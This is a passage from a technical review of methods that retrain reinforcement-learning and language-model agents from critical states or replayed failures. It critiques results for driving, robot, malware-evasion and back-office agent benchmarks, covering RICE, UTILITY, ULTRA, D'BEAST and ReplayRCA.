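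Most of these agents had learned with PPO. Cheng and colleagues also refined a Hopper agent that had learned with soft actor-critic (SAC), another common algorithm. They first trained a PPO-compatible network to imitate the agent, then applied RICE, which improved it more than the alternatives did. But part of the improvement came from switching algorithms, because further training with SAC made little progress, while ordinary PPO helped even without RICE.

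### Overfitting to the restart states

An agent that trains only from critical states can get better in those states but worse elsewhere. A policy network uses the same weights in every state, so an update that improves its behaviour in one state can worsen it in another. If the car from the earlier sections practised only from the merge onwards, it might forget how to pull out of a side road, and then do badly on a complete trip despite doing well in training.

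In *RICE*, Cheng and colleagues illustrate this with one malware-evasion agent. They retrained it in several ways and tested each version 500 times.

| Further training | Test starts from | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | normal start | 33.8% |
| Continued PPO | normal start | 38.8% |
| Critical states only | critical states | 50.8% |
| Critical states only | normal start | 36.2% |
| Normal and critical starts | normal start | 58.4% |
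| Normal and critical starts, with exploration bonus | normal start | 68.2% |

After training from critical states alone, the agent succeeded about half the time from those states but only 36.2% of the time from a normal start, slightly less than after continued PPO. Its behaviour from normal starts had changed almost completely, even though it had not trained from them. Mixing in normal starts raised the success rate by 22 points, and the exploration bonus added another ten.

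Cheng and colleagues treat the drop from 50.8% to 36.2% as evidence of overfitting. To support that interpretation, one would also need to know how often the original agent succeeded from the critical states. If those states were easier starting points, part of the drop would have existed before retraining.

The example is also more extreme than the average result. RICE more than doubled this agent's success rate, raising it by 34 points, compared with an average of 15 points in the main experiment. Training only from critical states in that experiment reached 50.1% in malware evasion, about the same as the 49.3% from continued PPO, so on average this task shows little sign of the problem.

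In network defence, training only from critical states lowered the score from −23.64 to −26.98, while the mixture with exploration raised it to −20.02. In HalfCheetah, training only from critical states raised the score to 2,085, compared with 2,133 for continued PPO. In Hopper, it did slightly better than continued PPO. Whether an agent overfits probably depends on how much the critical states differ from the rest of the episode. A hopping robot repeatedly passes through similar positions, so practice from one of them still covers most of what it needs.

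### A faulty reward

In the malware-evasion task, the explanation was more useful for finding a fault in the environment than for choosing restart states. Cheng and colleagues noticed episodes in which the agent repeated an action several times in a row. The environment gave a similar reward each time, but the mask network scored only the first action as important. It was strange that the agent earned anything for the repetitions, since they had almost no effect on the outcome. Continued PPO had also helped less than the researchers expected, so they examined the reward function.

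The reward at each step compared the current situation with the beginning of the episode instead of with the previous step. A driving simulator with the same fault would give the car points at every step for its total distance from the start. A car that drove 100 metres and then parked would keep collecting points for those 100 metres, so the agent would have less incentive to drive on. Most rewards before the end of an episode were also close to zero, which gave PPO little to learn from.

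Cheng and colleagues based the reward on the change since the previous step and scaled up the intermediate rewards. They then trained a new agent for as long as the original one, and it succeeded 72.0% of the time, up from 42.2%. This gain of about 30 percentage points was twice RICE's average gain in this task and required no restarts. Because they changed two things at once, the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed.

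Someone found this fault by investigating an odd explanation, which is also how Yu and colleagues found the simulator faults with AIRS. The mask network's output did not show that the reward was at fault. Refinement could not have removed the fault, since it trains the agent on whatever reward the environment provides.

### An agent that barely left its starting point

In Mountain Car, a car in a valley has an engine too weak to drive straight up the hill, so it has to roll back and forth to build up speed. Cheng and colleagues trained an agent with PPO for a million steps, but it still often got stuck at the starting point, and its trajectories contained nothing useful.

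The mask network can only score states that the agent visits, and here those states were all close to the start. Starting from any of them was no better than starting normally, so RICE performed like its exploration bonus alone. Training a mask network for such an agent is wasted effort, and a developer can easily identify this case by checking how far the recorded episodes get.

### Training away from mistakes

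The agent handles many critical states well, so a repair method could start from its failures or mistakes instead. Software testers find failures by fuzz testing, which means running a program on many varied inputs until something goes wrong. *Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2026) cites earlier work on repairing policies with data from such tests. Fuzz testing can find a failure without importance scores, but the repair method still has to trace the failed run back to the decision that caused it.

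In *UTILITY*, Liu and Zhu (2025) look for the mistaken actions themselves, scoring each recorded action by how much worse it is than the best action in that state. They estimate action values by training a copy of the agent on its recorded behaviour and running the copy in the simulator, rather than relying on the agent's own value estimates.

They use the actions with the largest losses to constrain further training. Each time the agent repeats one of these actions in the same state, it incurs a cost, and the expected total cost must stay within a set limit. For the car, this would discourage changing lanes at the merge but not reaching the merge.

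UTILITY also changes the reward. It first infers a reward function r̂ for which the agent's current behaviour would be the best possible. If the car keeps changing lanes, for instance, r̂ might include points for changing lanes. The difference between the true reward r and r̂ indicates what the agent has misunderstood. The agent then trains on

new reward = r + θ(s, a) × (r − r̂),

where θ is a learned weight for each state and action. If a lane change earns 0 in reality and 1 under r̂, a weight of 0.5 gives it a new reward of −0.5. An outer loop adjusts θ so that the policy trained on the new reward earns as much of the true reward as possible.

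Liu and Zhu tested the method on SAC agents for four simulated robots, including the four-legged Ant. The robots received their accumulated reward only once every 20 steps. The table shows average returns over five random seeds.

| Robot | Before | RICE | UTILITY | New reward only | Constraint only | Avoiding RICE's critical states |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 383 | 456 | 716 | 696 | 422 | 369 |
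| Hopper | 193 | 233 | 318 | 289 | 210 | 181 |
| Walker2d | 135 | 177 | 243 | 211 | 176 | 140 |
| Ant | 68 | 77 | 106 | 88 | 75 | 63 |

UTILITY improved the agents by 55% to 87%, far more than RICE did. When the agents received ordinary rewards at every step, UTILITY improved them by 20% to 48%.

Most of the improvement came from the new reward, which alone produced 94% of the gain in HalfCheetah and 53% in Ant. Part of its benefit comes from arriving at every step, which makes learning easier when the true reward is delayed and doesn't depend on explaining the agent. A version that learned a new reward without using r − r̂ still reached 611 in HalfCheetah.

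The constraint, which uses the identified mistakes, had a much smaller effect. Liu and Zhu write that the constraint alone did better than RICE, but in their results with delayed rewards, it scored slightly below RICE for all four robots. With ordinary rewards, it scored higher for two of the four. Many of these differences are smaller than the standard deviations. Knowing which actions to avoid may help only a little because the agent still has to learn what to do instead.

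The last column of the table comes from an experiment in which Liu and Zhu told the agent to avoid the critical states that RICE had found. The agent did worse than with no refinement on three of the four robots, and on all four with ordinary rewards. Most of the drops were small, but a decline makes sense because a critical state can be one that the agent must pass through to succeed, and avoiding such a state does not repair anything.

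### Advice from a language model

In RICE, the agent finds better actions by exploring. In ULTRA, the method in *LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, GPT-4o picks the critical states and also suggests actions.

The method can use the model's advice in two ways. It can store the model's proposed actions in a table, as EDGE's repair method does, and have the agent take them while it continues to train with PPO. Alternatively, it can have the model rate the agent's actions in the critical states and add the ratings to the reward.

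In Pong, the average return rose from 0.3 to 0.4 with suggested actions, 0.5 with ratings and 0.8 with both. If a win counts as +1 and a loss as −1, an average of 0.3 means winning 65% of games and 0.8 means winning 90%. With both kinds of advice, the score rose from 3,572 to 3,987 in Hopper, from 3,640 to 4,206 in Walker2d and from 5,865 to 6,250 in Ant.

Two further experiments help to separate the choice of states from the model's advice. One kept the model's ratings but took the critical states from StateMask. The other kept the model's critical states but replaced its ratings with RICE's exploration bonus. Together with RICE and the ratings-only version of ULTRA, they give four combinations for Hopper:

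| Critical states from | Exploration bonus | Language model's ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Mask network | 3,756 | 3,802 |
| Language model | 3,789 | 3,891 |

Both changes helped, and replacing the bonus with ratings helped slightly more than having the language model choose the states instead of the mask. The four combinations ranked in the same order in Pong, scoring 0.3, 0.4, 0.35 and 0.5. But the standard deviations in Hopper were about 70 points, larger than most of the differences between combinations. The experiments also didn't test ratings in randomly chosen states, so they don't show whether the model has to pick the right moments or just give sensible feedback often enough.

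Some of the knowledge in the Pong experiment came from people, who explained in the prompt which paddle positions would catch the ball, when a point was lost, and how to work out where the ball was heading. A developer who can write such instructions already understands the game well. For a task whose failures nobody understands, the model would have much less information to work with.

### RICE in other researchers' experiments

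*UTILITY* and *LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* both compared their methods with RICE, so their results also provide a check on RICE's. The table shows how much RICE raised the return in each paper. The results for simulated robots are from tasks that give a reward at every step.

| Task | *RICE* | *UTILITY* | *LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 2.9% | 2.0% | 5.2% |
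| Walker2d | 5.7% | 3.8% | 2.2% |
| HalfCheetah | 5.7% | 2.2% | not tested |
| Ant | not tested | 7.5% | 1.1% |
| Pong | not tested | not tested | 0% |

The robot results agree fairly well, considering that the agents, training algorithms and episode lengths differed. RICE improved performance slightly each time, though in *UTILITY* the improvement was smaller than the standard deviations. Liu and Zhu measured larger gains for RICE, between 13% and 32%, when rewards were delayed, which fits the pattern that restarts help more when rewards are sparse.

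Pong does not fit that pattern, because RICE did not improve the agent at all, even though rewards in the game are also sparse and mask networks find its critical states easily. *LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* used RICE's published code, but both groups were promoting their own methods and had less reason to find the best settings for a competitor. Neither group compared critical states with random ones, and neither tested selfish mining or network defence, where that comparison had favoured RICE most clearly.

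## Driving agents and collisions

Driving is a good setting for testing whether retraining from critical states fixes an agent's failures. A crash is an obvious failure, its cause often occurs a few seconds earlier, and researchers can use a simulator to compare crash rates before and after retraining. However, the main experiment that retrained a driving agent from critical states measured its reward, not its crashes.

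### The driving task in RICE

Cheng and colleagues tested RICE on a MetaDrive task in which a car has to cross a flow of traffic and reach its destination, with penalties for hitting another vehicle or leaving the road. RICE started a quarter of its training episodes in critical states and the rest normally.

| Further training | Average reward | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.30 | 2.25 |
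| Continued PPO | 13.37 | 3.10 |
| Jump-start reinforcement learning (guided by the old policy) | 11.26 | 3.66 |
| Critical states only | 7.62 | 1.77 |
| RICE with random states | 11.72 | 1.77 |
| RICE with StateMask's original mask | 16.28 | 2.33 |
| RICE | 17.03 | 1.65 |

RICE raised the reward by 6.73 points, while the same method with random restart states raised it by 1.42. The gap is about three times either group's standard deviation, so driving is one of the clearest cases in which the choice of states mattered. The gain did not depend on the simplified mask network, since the original mask did nearly as well. Random restarts scored lower than continued PPO, but that difference is small compared with the spread of the results.

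Training only from critical states made the driver worse. Cheng and colleagues blame overfitting to the restart states, which is plausible, but their evidence comes from malware evasion, not driving. If many of the restart states already led to a crash, the car would also have seen few examples of good driving. RICE adds both normal starts and an exploration bonus, so the table doesn't let us tell which of the two prevented the decline.

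### One collision before and after retraining

Cheng and colleagues also show a crash in which a green car, driven by the original agent, hits a pink car and never reaches its destination. The mask network gives its highest score to an earlier step, when the green car switches across two lanes into the pink car's lane. After the agent is retrained with RICE, the green car takes another path, avoids the collision and reaches its destination.

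The example shows that a mask network can mark a decision well before the impact, while the agent can still act differently, and that the retrained policy can handle at least one situation that the old policy could not. But retraining changed the whole policy, so the new drive does not prove that the lane change caused the crash. Replaying the original drive with only the lane change removed would test that. A driver retrained from random states might also have avoided the pink car. One pair of drives can't show how often the car still crashes, or whether it now crashes in places where it used to be safe.

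We can't answer these questions from the average rewards, because they combine collisions with progress along the road. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a completed trip earns 20 points, an early crash leaves the car with 5, and a late crash leaves it with 14. A driver that crashes early on 20% of its trips averages 17 points, and so does one that crashes late on half of its trips. An increase from 10.30 to 17.03 therefore can't be converted into a number of prevented collisions, because some of it could come from cars that get further before they crash.

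### Sharing critical states between drivers

*MAGIC-MASK* (Maliha and Hougen, 2025) uses critical states during the original training instead of using them to repair a trained agent. Several agents learn with PPO in separate copies of an environment, and each has its own mask network. If the mask's output for a state is above 0.5, the agent follows its policy, and otherwise it acts at random. Every 50 steps, all the agents receive a list of the most critical states found so far, which they use to direct their exploration towards states that the others have not yet tested.

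In a simulated highway task, the agents reached an average reward of 15, compared with 13 for StateMask and 12 for EDGE. In Pong, they reached 22.5, compared with 19.8 for StateMask. They also learned faster, reaching a target reward after about 1.6 million steps instead of 2.0 million on the highway, and after 1.3 million instead of 1.5 million in Pong. Without the shared list, the highway reward was 12.4.

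There are reasons to be careful with these results. A game of Atari Pong ends at 21 points, so an average of 22.5 is impossible under the usual scoring, and the paper must be using a different scale. The main loss for the mask only pushes its average output towards 0.5. A mask that gave every state 0.5 would satisfy it, so finding critical states must depend on extra terms that the paper describes only briefly. The paper also describes the states the agents share in two incompatible ways, once as those where the agents acted at random and once as those where the mask's output was above 0.5.

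Randomizing the actions at the marked steps lowered the highway reward by 15.0%, compared with 12.1% for StateMask. A larger drop is better in this test, and this was the largest among the five methods Maliha and Hougen compared, although they call it the smallest.

The paper's evidence of safer driving is one picture in which an ordinary agent merges into dense traffic and the paper's agent picks the lane with the widest gaps. The paper reports no collision rates, so its highway result has the same limitation as RICE's.

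### Tracing a choice back to training

A developer who has found the decisive lane change may also want to know where in training the car learned to make it. *D'BEAST* (Irfan, Khatim and Arief, 2026) searches the agent's training log for the answer. The agent drives in CARLA, another driving simulator, and chooses a combination of steering and pedals every 0.2 seconds. It stores its action values in a table instead of a neural network, so replaying the log reproduces the trained agent exactly.

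They called a training step a bad experience if the car crashed, left the road or broke a lesser safety rule, such as failing to yield to a pedestrian. They then replayed the log in three ways: unchanged, without the bad experiences, and with the bad experiences but without their penalties. The final task was a 232-metre loop with four right turns, a parked vehicle and a pedestrian. The agent given the unchanged log reached the goal from 33 of 40 starting positions, while the other two agents never reached it.

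The agent had evidently learned something essential from its mistakes, but part of the collapse could come from losing updates. The bad experiences made up about 22% of the updates in that stage, and Irfan and colleagues did not try removing an equal number of ordinary experiences. In three of the six training stages, removing the bad experiences or their penalties made almost no difference.

They also looked for the experiences behind single decisions. They examined 47 decisions that the altered agents made shortly before failing, when the unchanged agent would have acted differently. In 46 cases, removing a small group of bad experiences (median size one), or only their penalties, made the unchanged agent choose the failing action too.

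In one case, the agent braked and steered left, while the failing agent accelerated straight ahead. The search traced this choice to training episode 435, in which going straight had taken the car off the road. The agent valued braking and steering left 6.14 points above going straight with that experience in the log, but 1.49 points below it without the experience. When Irfan and colleagues kept the experience but removed its penalty, the agent still valued braking and steering left more, by 0.48 points. The penalty therefore explains most of the preference, but the rest of the recorded event was enough to change the agent's choice.

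A mask network searches for the step that mattered in an episode. D'BEAST starts from a chosen step and searches for the training data behind the agent's decision, which could help a developer find a badly designed penalty. D'BEAST is less suited to a driving agent that crashes because it never tried the better action, since the log has no record of that action.

D'BEAST's rule for choosing the step also has a weakness. It looks at the failing agent's final ten decisions and selects the last one where the unchanged agent would have acted differently. In nine test drives, Irfan and colleagues let the failing agent drive up to that point and then handed control to the unchanged agent, which reached the goal only three times. In the other six, the handover came 0.2 to 0.8 seconds before the car left the road, too late to recover. So even when a better driver would have acted differently, the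 crash may already be unavoidable, and restarting training from that moment might be useless.

### Searching for dangerous situations

*Adaptive Failure Search Using Critical States from Domain Experts* (Du and Driggs-Campbell, 2023) uses critical states to find a self-driving car's failures. Its search program controls the eight vehicles nearest to the car on a simulated three-lane highway and tries to cause a collision. The program earns reward for leading the car into critical states along the way.

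At first, a state's criticality score was the highest of the car's own action values minus their average. This barely improved on a simple reward based on the distance to the car in front, and the paper gives two reasons. A car boxed in at safe distances has only one good action, so the formula gives the state a high score even though nothing dangerous is happening. It also gives a low score to the moments just before a collision.

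They therefore asked people to label states as dangerous or safe and trained a neural network to predict the labels. The search program used the network's predictions when they were confident and the distance to the car in front otherwise. In one of two starting situations, the median share of states in the failures it found that were unsafe under a published set of safe-distance rules rose from 21% to 32%.

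Searching for the most dangerous moments is a sensible way to find bad driving, but a poor way to choose where to restart training, because by then it may be too late to prevent the crash. Du and Driggs-Campbell did not retrain the driver, and their result is about how unsafe the failures were, not how often the car crashed.

In 2023, Feng, Sun and colleagues trained the traffic around a tested autonomous car using only data from safety-critical states (*Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*). They count a state as critical if a crash could follow within a short time, such as one second. In one experiment, the eight vehicles nearest the tested car were trained to make it crash. Removing the uncritical states discarded 99.3% of the recorded steps. The vehicles learned to cause more crashes when trained on only the critical data, whereas training on all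 the data got stuck from the beginning.

The two methods differ enough that this does not conflict with the poor result of training RICE's driver only from critical states. Feng and colleagues discard data but leave the start of each episode unchanged. Their background vehicles also follow ordinary human driving patterns except at selected moments, so the network has little to learn about the rest of the trip, whereas RICE's driver has to control the car from the start to the destination.

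For judging a repair, the more useful part of their work is a way to measure very low crash rates. On a 400-metre stretch of simulated highway, the tested car crashed about once in 6.3 million runs in ordinary traffic, but about once in 312 runs in the trained traffic. To estimate the ordinary rate from the trained traffic, the program weights each crash by its probability in ordinary traffic divided by its probability in the trained traffic. If a sequence of manoeuvres occurs in one run in a thousand in ordinary traffic but in half of the runs in the trained traffic, a crash that results from it counts as 1/500 of a crash.

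This produced an accurate estimate from about 91,000 runs on average, instead of 190 million. The same traffic also worked for a second driver it had not been trained against, which matters when comparing a driver before and after retraining. Feng and colleagues leave training the tested car itself to future work.

### Learning from the seconds before a crash

Several studies from 2026 use a driving agent's own failures to correct it. *RefineDrive* (2026) runs a trained agent on its training scenarios and collects the cases in which the agent causes a collision or leaves the road. It first trains the agent on corrected versions of those cases, then continues with reinforcement learning.

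Gong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Mistakes*, look for the point where a correction is still possible. When their driving agent crashes or leaves the road, the program goes back over the preceding four seconds in steps of 0.1 seconds. At each step, it scores up to 1,024 paths from a fixed library of 4,096 for safety, progress, comfort and similar qualities. If no path is acceptable, it discards the state as unrecoverable. Otherwise, it trains the agent to prefer the better paths. The program also corrects near misses and cases where the agent waits or moves at the wrong time. To prevent forgetting, it mixes in corrections from earlier rounds.

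They tested the method on 272 difficult scenarios based on recorded traffic. The scores below run up to 100, and higher is better.

| Round of correction | Overall | Collisions | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 60.67 | 75.55 | 94.81 |
| 1 | 71.64 | 91.36 | 74.68 |
| 2 | 78.63 | 91.54 | 87.78 |
| 5 | 83.52 | 93.20 | 91.80 |

After the first round, the driver had far fewer problems with collisions but made much less progress. Gong and colleagues suggest that it had become too cautious. Later rounds restored most of the progress while keeping the gain in safety. Without the reminders of earlier corrections, the overall score reached only 76.17 after five rounds.

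Extra exposure to the test scenarios does not by itself explain the improvement. When Gong and colleagues trained the driver on recordings of human driving in the same scenarios, its overall score rose by only 0.12 points. They also tested their correction with vehicles that react to the car instead of following their recorded paths, and the overall score rose from 65.25 to 78.38. But both tests used the same scenarios on which they had corrected the driver, so the results do not show how it would do in new traffic.

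Gong and colleagues supply a better action from the library, whereas RICE lets the agent find one by trial and error. Their experiments did not test the same corrections at randomly chosen recoverable states, so they can't show how much the four-second window contributes.

A driving agent can also correct its actions before taking them. In *CorrectionPlanner*, Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026) use a second network to predict whether a proposed movement will lead to a collision within a short time, such as 2.5 seconds. If it predicts a collision, the agent proposes another movement. They report a collision rate more than 20% lower than those of other learned planners on one benchmark. They, too, point out that correcting the last step before a crash may be too late. Their system checks every step as it drives, so it doesn't need to find the critical step after an episode ends.

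### What a convincing test needs

A convincing test would measure collisions and include a random-state control. Cheng and colleagues include the control but don't report a collision rate, while Gong and colleagues report a collision score without the control.

A test of the retrained driver should count collisions in traffic that was not used to find the critical states, retrain the driver or choose the settings. The rarer crashes are, the more trips the test needs. If retraining cuts crashes from 10% of trips to 5%, 500 trips each with the original and retrained drivers will probably reveal the difference. If it cuts them from 1% to 0.5%, the same number of trips would produce only about five crashes before retraining and two or three after, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Detecting that improvement reliably would take about 4,700 trips with each driver, or a method like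 that of Feng and colleagues. The whole procedure should also be repeated with several separately trained drivers, because a single driver may improve by luck.

Collisions need a clear definition because one crash can produce several contacts. *CRAFT* (2026) describes a simulated scenario in which a cyclist keeps moving after an accident and touches the car repeatedly. Its revised test ends the drive at the first collision and ignores contacts at very low speed.

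The random-state control should use the same mixture of normal starts and restarts, the same exploration bonus and equally careful tuning. A third group that always restarts a few seconds before a crash would also be informative. The simulator records when each crash happens, so this rule needs no mask network. If the rule worked as well as the mask network, the explanation would add little. Restarting from random states in failed trips would be another useful comparison, since states from all trips include many uneventful ones.

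All groups should also use the same total amount of computation. RICE's mask network for the driving task was trained on about 2.4 million samples before refinement began, and each critical restart then requires an extra episode driven by the old policy. Continued PPO should get an equivalent amount of additional training. Otherwise, RICE may outperform it partly because it used more computation.

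Finally, the test has to check for new failures. Suppose the old driver crashes on 100 of 1,000 test trips and the new one on 60. The new driver may have avoided 40 of the old crashes and added none, or avoided 80 and added 40 on other trips. Running both drivers on the same trips would distinguish these cases. In the second case, a developer might well reject the new driver if its new crashes are more severe.

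A car can also avoid collisions by driving very slowly or stopping. In *ReBound* (2026), a study of small-scale racing, one version of the driver had a lower collision rate than a competing method but drove at only 0.59 metres per second on one course. Another method had few collisions because it stopped in front of walls. Results should therefore include how many trips the car completes, how long they take, and how often it leaves the road or gets stuck.

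## Replaying failed runs of language-model agents

Language models now carry out tasks that take dozens or hundreds of steps, using tools such as a web browser, a database or a program that issues refunds. Such a run is also a trajectory, in which each action is a tool call and the state is the current state of the websites or databases plus the text the agent has read so far. The result usually becomes clear only at the end, and an early mistake can ruin everything after it. For example, an agent handling a complaint about late deliveries might overlook a memo that changes the promised dates, then take forty careful steps to calculate the wrong refund.

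In some ways these runs are easier to study than a drive through traffic. The record is readable text, so a person or another model can search it for the mistake. If the tools act on a simulated database, a program can often restore the situation before any step, including the agent's memory, which is mostly the transcript. Researchers can then test a diagnosis by correcting the suspected mistake and letting the agent continue.

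### Matching a human label

The best-known benchmark, Who&When, does not run that test. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced it as a collection of 184 failed runs from 127 systems in which several language-model agents work together. Each run has a label giving the agent and step responsible for the earliest decisive mistake, meaning one whose correction would have turned the failure into a success.

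The three expert annotators applied the definition by reading, without running the experiment it describes. They spent about 84 hours on the task, were unsure of 15% to 30% of their labels, and settled the doubtful cases by discussion. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) object in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* that someone reading a finished transcript cannot tell a cause of the failure from something that merely accompanied it.

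The definition also assumes that the agents do everything right after the correction. Taken literally, this would make an early, harmless mistake decisive, because the run would succeed if everything after it went well. Annotators therefore have to judge which mistakes mattered. In *TRAJDEBUG*, Qi, Yin and colleagues (2026) found 381 mistakes in 50 failed runs. The agents later repaired 62% of the mistakes other than the critical one in each run. Another 7% had no consequences, as when an agent miscounted its search results but never used the count.

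TRAJDEBUG, the method in that paper, uses a language model to filter out such mistakes. The model checks each step for contradictions with the task, earlier results or the agent's reasoning, and must quote both sides of any contradiction. It then checks whether the agent corrected the mistake and whether the mistake affected the final result or used up more than half the run. It picks the critical mistake from those that remain.

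The table shows how often the chosen step exactly matched the label. The first two rows cover the two parts of Who&When, and the others come from a collection that Qi and colleagues labelled themselves.

| Failed runs | Average steps | Same model, asked directly | Best alternative | TRAJDEBUG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent team designed by people | 51.6 | 17.2% | 27.6% | 22.4% |
| Agent teams assembled by a program | 8.7 | 42.1% | 46.8% | 48.4% |
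| Customer service | 29.3 | 42.8% | 52.5% | 52.8% |
| Programming | 119.7 | 17.4% | 17.4% | 24.4% |

In 2025, the best method Zhang and colleagues tried found the labelled step in 14.2% of the Who&When runs. TRAJDEBUG found it in about 40%. Much of that success comes from the short runs, where a random guess would be right at least 11% of the time. On the longer Who&When runs, a stronger model did better when simply asked for the step.

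Oh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training*, look for the mistake by comparing two versions of a language model, one from before reinforcement learning and one from after it. They score each action with

advantage = β × log( probability after training / probability before training ),

where β is a constant that controls how strongly training keeps the model close to its earlier version. If the earlier version gives an action a probability of 10% and the later one gives it 2%, the logarithm is about −1.6, a sign that training has taught the model to avoid such actions. The method predicts that the step with the lowest score is the decisive mistake. Dividing by the earlier probability helps because tool calls contain unusual strings, which have low probabilities even when the call is correct.

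On the Who&When runs of the human-designed team, this score roughly matched AgenTracer, a model trained to find such steps. The method needs no labels or replays, but its formula gives the exact advantage only if the trained model is optimal for its training objective. A model with the same blind spot as the failed agent would also score the mistake highly, much as a flawed agent's own action values do. Oh and colleagues also chose whichever way of combining word scores into a step score worked best on each task, so their results are somewhat optimistic.

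### Scoring a diagnosis by its correction

Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, replace the label with an experiment:

1. A diagnosing model receives the task, the list of tools and the complete failed run. It learns that the run failed, but not why.
2. It names one step and one replacement action.
3. The program restores the environment to the moment before that step by repeating the recorded actions, and checks that every tool reply matches the recording exactly.
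4. The program carries out the replacement and shows the result to the original agent, which finishes the task alone.
5. The program repeats the continuation five times, then does the same with the agent's original action in place of the replacement.

The score, which Canale and Soulis call causal repair, is

score = (success rate with the replacement) − (success rate with the original action).

The second term serves as a placebo control, because the agent's choices involve chance and it may succeed on a second try without help. When Canale and Soulis restarted runs at random steps and kept the original action, the agents still succeeded 27.7% of the time, probably because an early restart lets them redo most of the task. Fidelity tests usually lack such a control.

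The diagnosing model cannot add advice to the replacement action, because the program deletes or shortens free text. The replacement can help only through the action itself, for example by opening a document that the agent had skipped.

The tasks simulate the back office of an online shop. Agents compensate customers for late deliveries, handle product recalls and record damaged stock. The tasks include traps such as an outdated policy or a second customer with the same name, and some information is in photographed forms and QR codes. A program checks the final database against the correct result, and refunds must be exact to the cent.

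Canale and Soulis collected failures from small models. They kept a failure only if the model failed the same task in at least two of three attempts and rarely recovered when restarted at its first irreversible action. This left 62 failures, averaging 66 steps each. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash produced 41 of the 62, and none came from the damaged-stock tasks.

### Thirteen models as diagnosers

The next table gives the scores for seven of the thirteen models, in percentage points. The other six scored between Grok 4.7 and Claude Haiku 5.5. The last column shows how often each model chose the step that the other models chose most often.

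| Diagnosis by | Score | Chose the most common step |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.7 | 51.3 | 79% |
| Kimi K3 | 48.4 | 74% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48.4 | 74% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 45.2 | 84% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.9 | 87% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36.1 | 66% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 32.3 | 68% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, restricted to the last step | 28.1 | |
| Random step, original action | −0.6 | |

A single action chosen by a good model therefore rescued about half of the replays that would otherwise have failed. None of the 78 pairwise differences between models was significant after correction for multiple comparisons, so their order means little. The Claude models also ran below their highest reasoning setting, at which Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 47.4.

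Every model failed to repair the same five runs. Runs that ended with three or more kinds of error were especially hard to repair, with an average score of 13.4, because one action can rarely undo several independent mistakes.

The restriction to the last step tests the shortcut of always naming that step. Canale and Soulis cite earlier work in which this shortcut matched the label in 67% to 96% of cases on existing benchmarks. In their own test, GPT-6.1 Sol did 17 points worse under the restriction, even though it could still choose any action at that step.

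Research on games and driving simulators mostly lacks a test like this one, which replays a specific correction to see whether it would have prevented the failure. The fidelity test measures only how sensitive the result is to random actions. The difference is especially large for agents that use tools, because a random tool call would almost never refund the right order for the exact amount. ULTRA already uses a language model to suggest better actions in recorded games, but its main test is whether the agent improves with training.

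### The root cause and the best place for a repair

In one failed run of 44 steps, the agent issued refunds for late deliveries and then sent the customer an email that did not pass the check. The diagnosing models proposed several repairs:

| Step | Replacement | Successes with it | Successes with original action | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 43 | Send a corrected email (seven models) | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 80 |
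| 34 | Look up a particular order (two models) | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 60 |
| 34 | Look up a different order (one model) | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 20 |
| 42 | Change the amount of a refund (one model) | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 | −60 |

The remaining two models also rewrote the email and scored 60. Looking up the right order gave the agent information it could use, while looking up a different order at the same step helped much less. Changing the refund did harm, so acting on a plausible diagnosis can make things worse. But a score based on only five replays of each kind is imprecise. If the true success rate were 50% for both kinds, the difference between the observed rates would have a standard deviation of 32 points from chance alone. The averages over 62 runs are much more reliable.

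The best step to repair may come long after the original mistake. Canale and Soulis give the example of an agent that skips the policy document at step 5 and issues a wrong refund at step 40. Suppose opening the document at step 5 leads to success 60% of the time, because the agent can still go wrong in the next 35 steps, while issuing the right refund at step 40 leads to success 95% of the time. Step 40 then gets the higher score, but an annotator looking for the root cause would choose step 5.

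Step 40 is the better step to correct if the goal is to rescue this one run, but a developer who wants to retrain the agent may learn more from step 5, since the refund at step 40 may have been a reasonable conclusion from incomplete information. Replays can also support retraining if researchers test corrections at several steps and look for the earliest one that helps, instead of keeping only the one with the highest score.

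Canale and Soulis had no human labels, so they compared each model's answer with the step that most other models chose. GPT-6 Astra agreed with this common step most often but ranked only eighth in repair. Still, answers that named the common step scored 48.1 on average, against 30.5 for other answers, so agreement gives some indication of where a repair will work.

Qi and colleagues tested TRAJDEBUG's diagnoses by adding advice based on them to the agent's instructions and rerunning each failed task from the beginning. Average success over three sets of tasks rose from 78.1% to 88.9%, which means about 28 of the 57 failed tasks succeeded when rerun. About 24 succeeded with advice from a simpler diagnosis, and about 20 with advice based on the agent's general reflection on the run. Qi and colleagues didn't rerun the tasks without advice, so some of these successes may just reflect a second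 attempt.

A second experiment avoids this problem. Qi and colleagues collected advice from failures on a third of the tasks, then gave it to the agent for a single attempt at each of the remaining tasks. The success rate rose by 5.7 percentage points on average, or about ten extra tasks out of 176. This suggests that some of the advice was useful beyond the run it came from.

### Corrections from a stronger model

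A successful replay does not show that the failed agent could have found the correction itself. In the email example, the diagnosing model had to work out what the message should contain, and it may have been better at the task than the agent. The same problem affects the 117 diagnoses in *ReplayRCA* that targeted the last step of a run. They succeeded 90% of the time, but they left the agent almost nothing to do.

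Replacement actions that made the agent read something left it more of the work than those that redid the faulty operation directly. They scored 41.1 on average, compared with 46.5 for the direct repairs. The comparison is imperfect because the two groups repaired different failures, but the scores show that many agents could finish the task once they had the missing information.

The program could also restore the same step without imposing an action and let the agent choose again several times. If the agent sometimes picked a good action, further training by trial and error could reinforce it. If it never did, the developer would probably have to supply the right action.

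### Retraining on the steps where runs diverge

*RMSWeb* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) trains agents to use websites, with a stronger model supplying the right actions. The agents start as two versions of the Qwen3-VL model, with about 8 billion and 32 billion parameters, and first learn to imitate successful runs by GPT-5.1. They then handle most steps well, so the next stage concentrates on the steps where they still fail.

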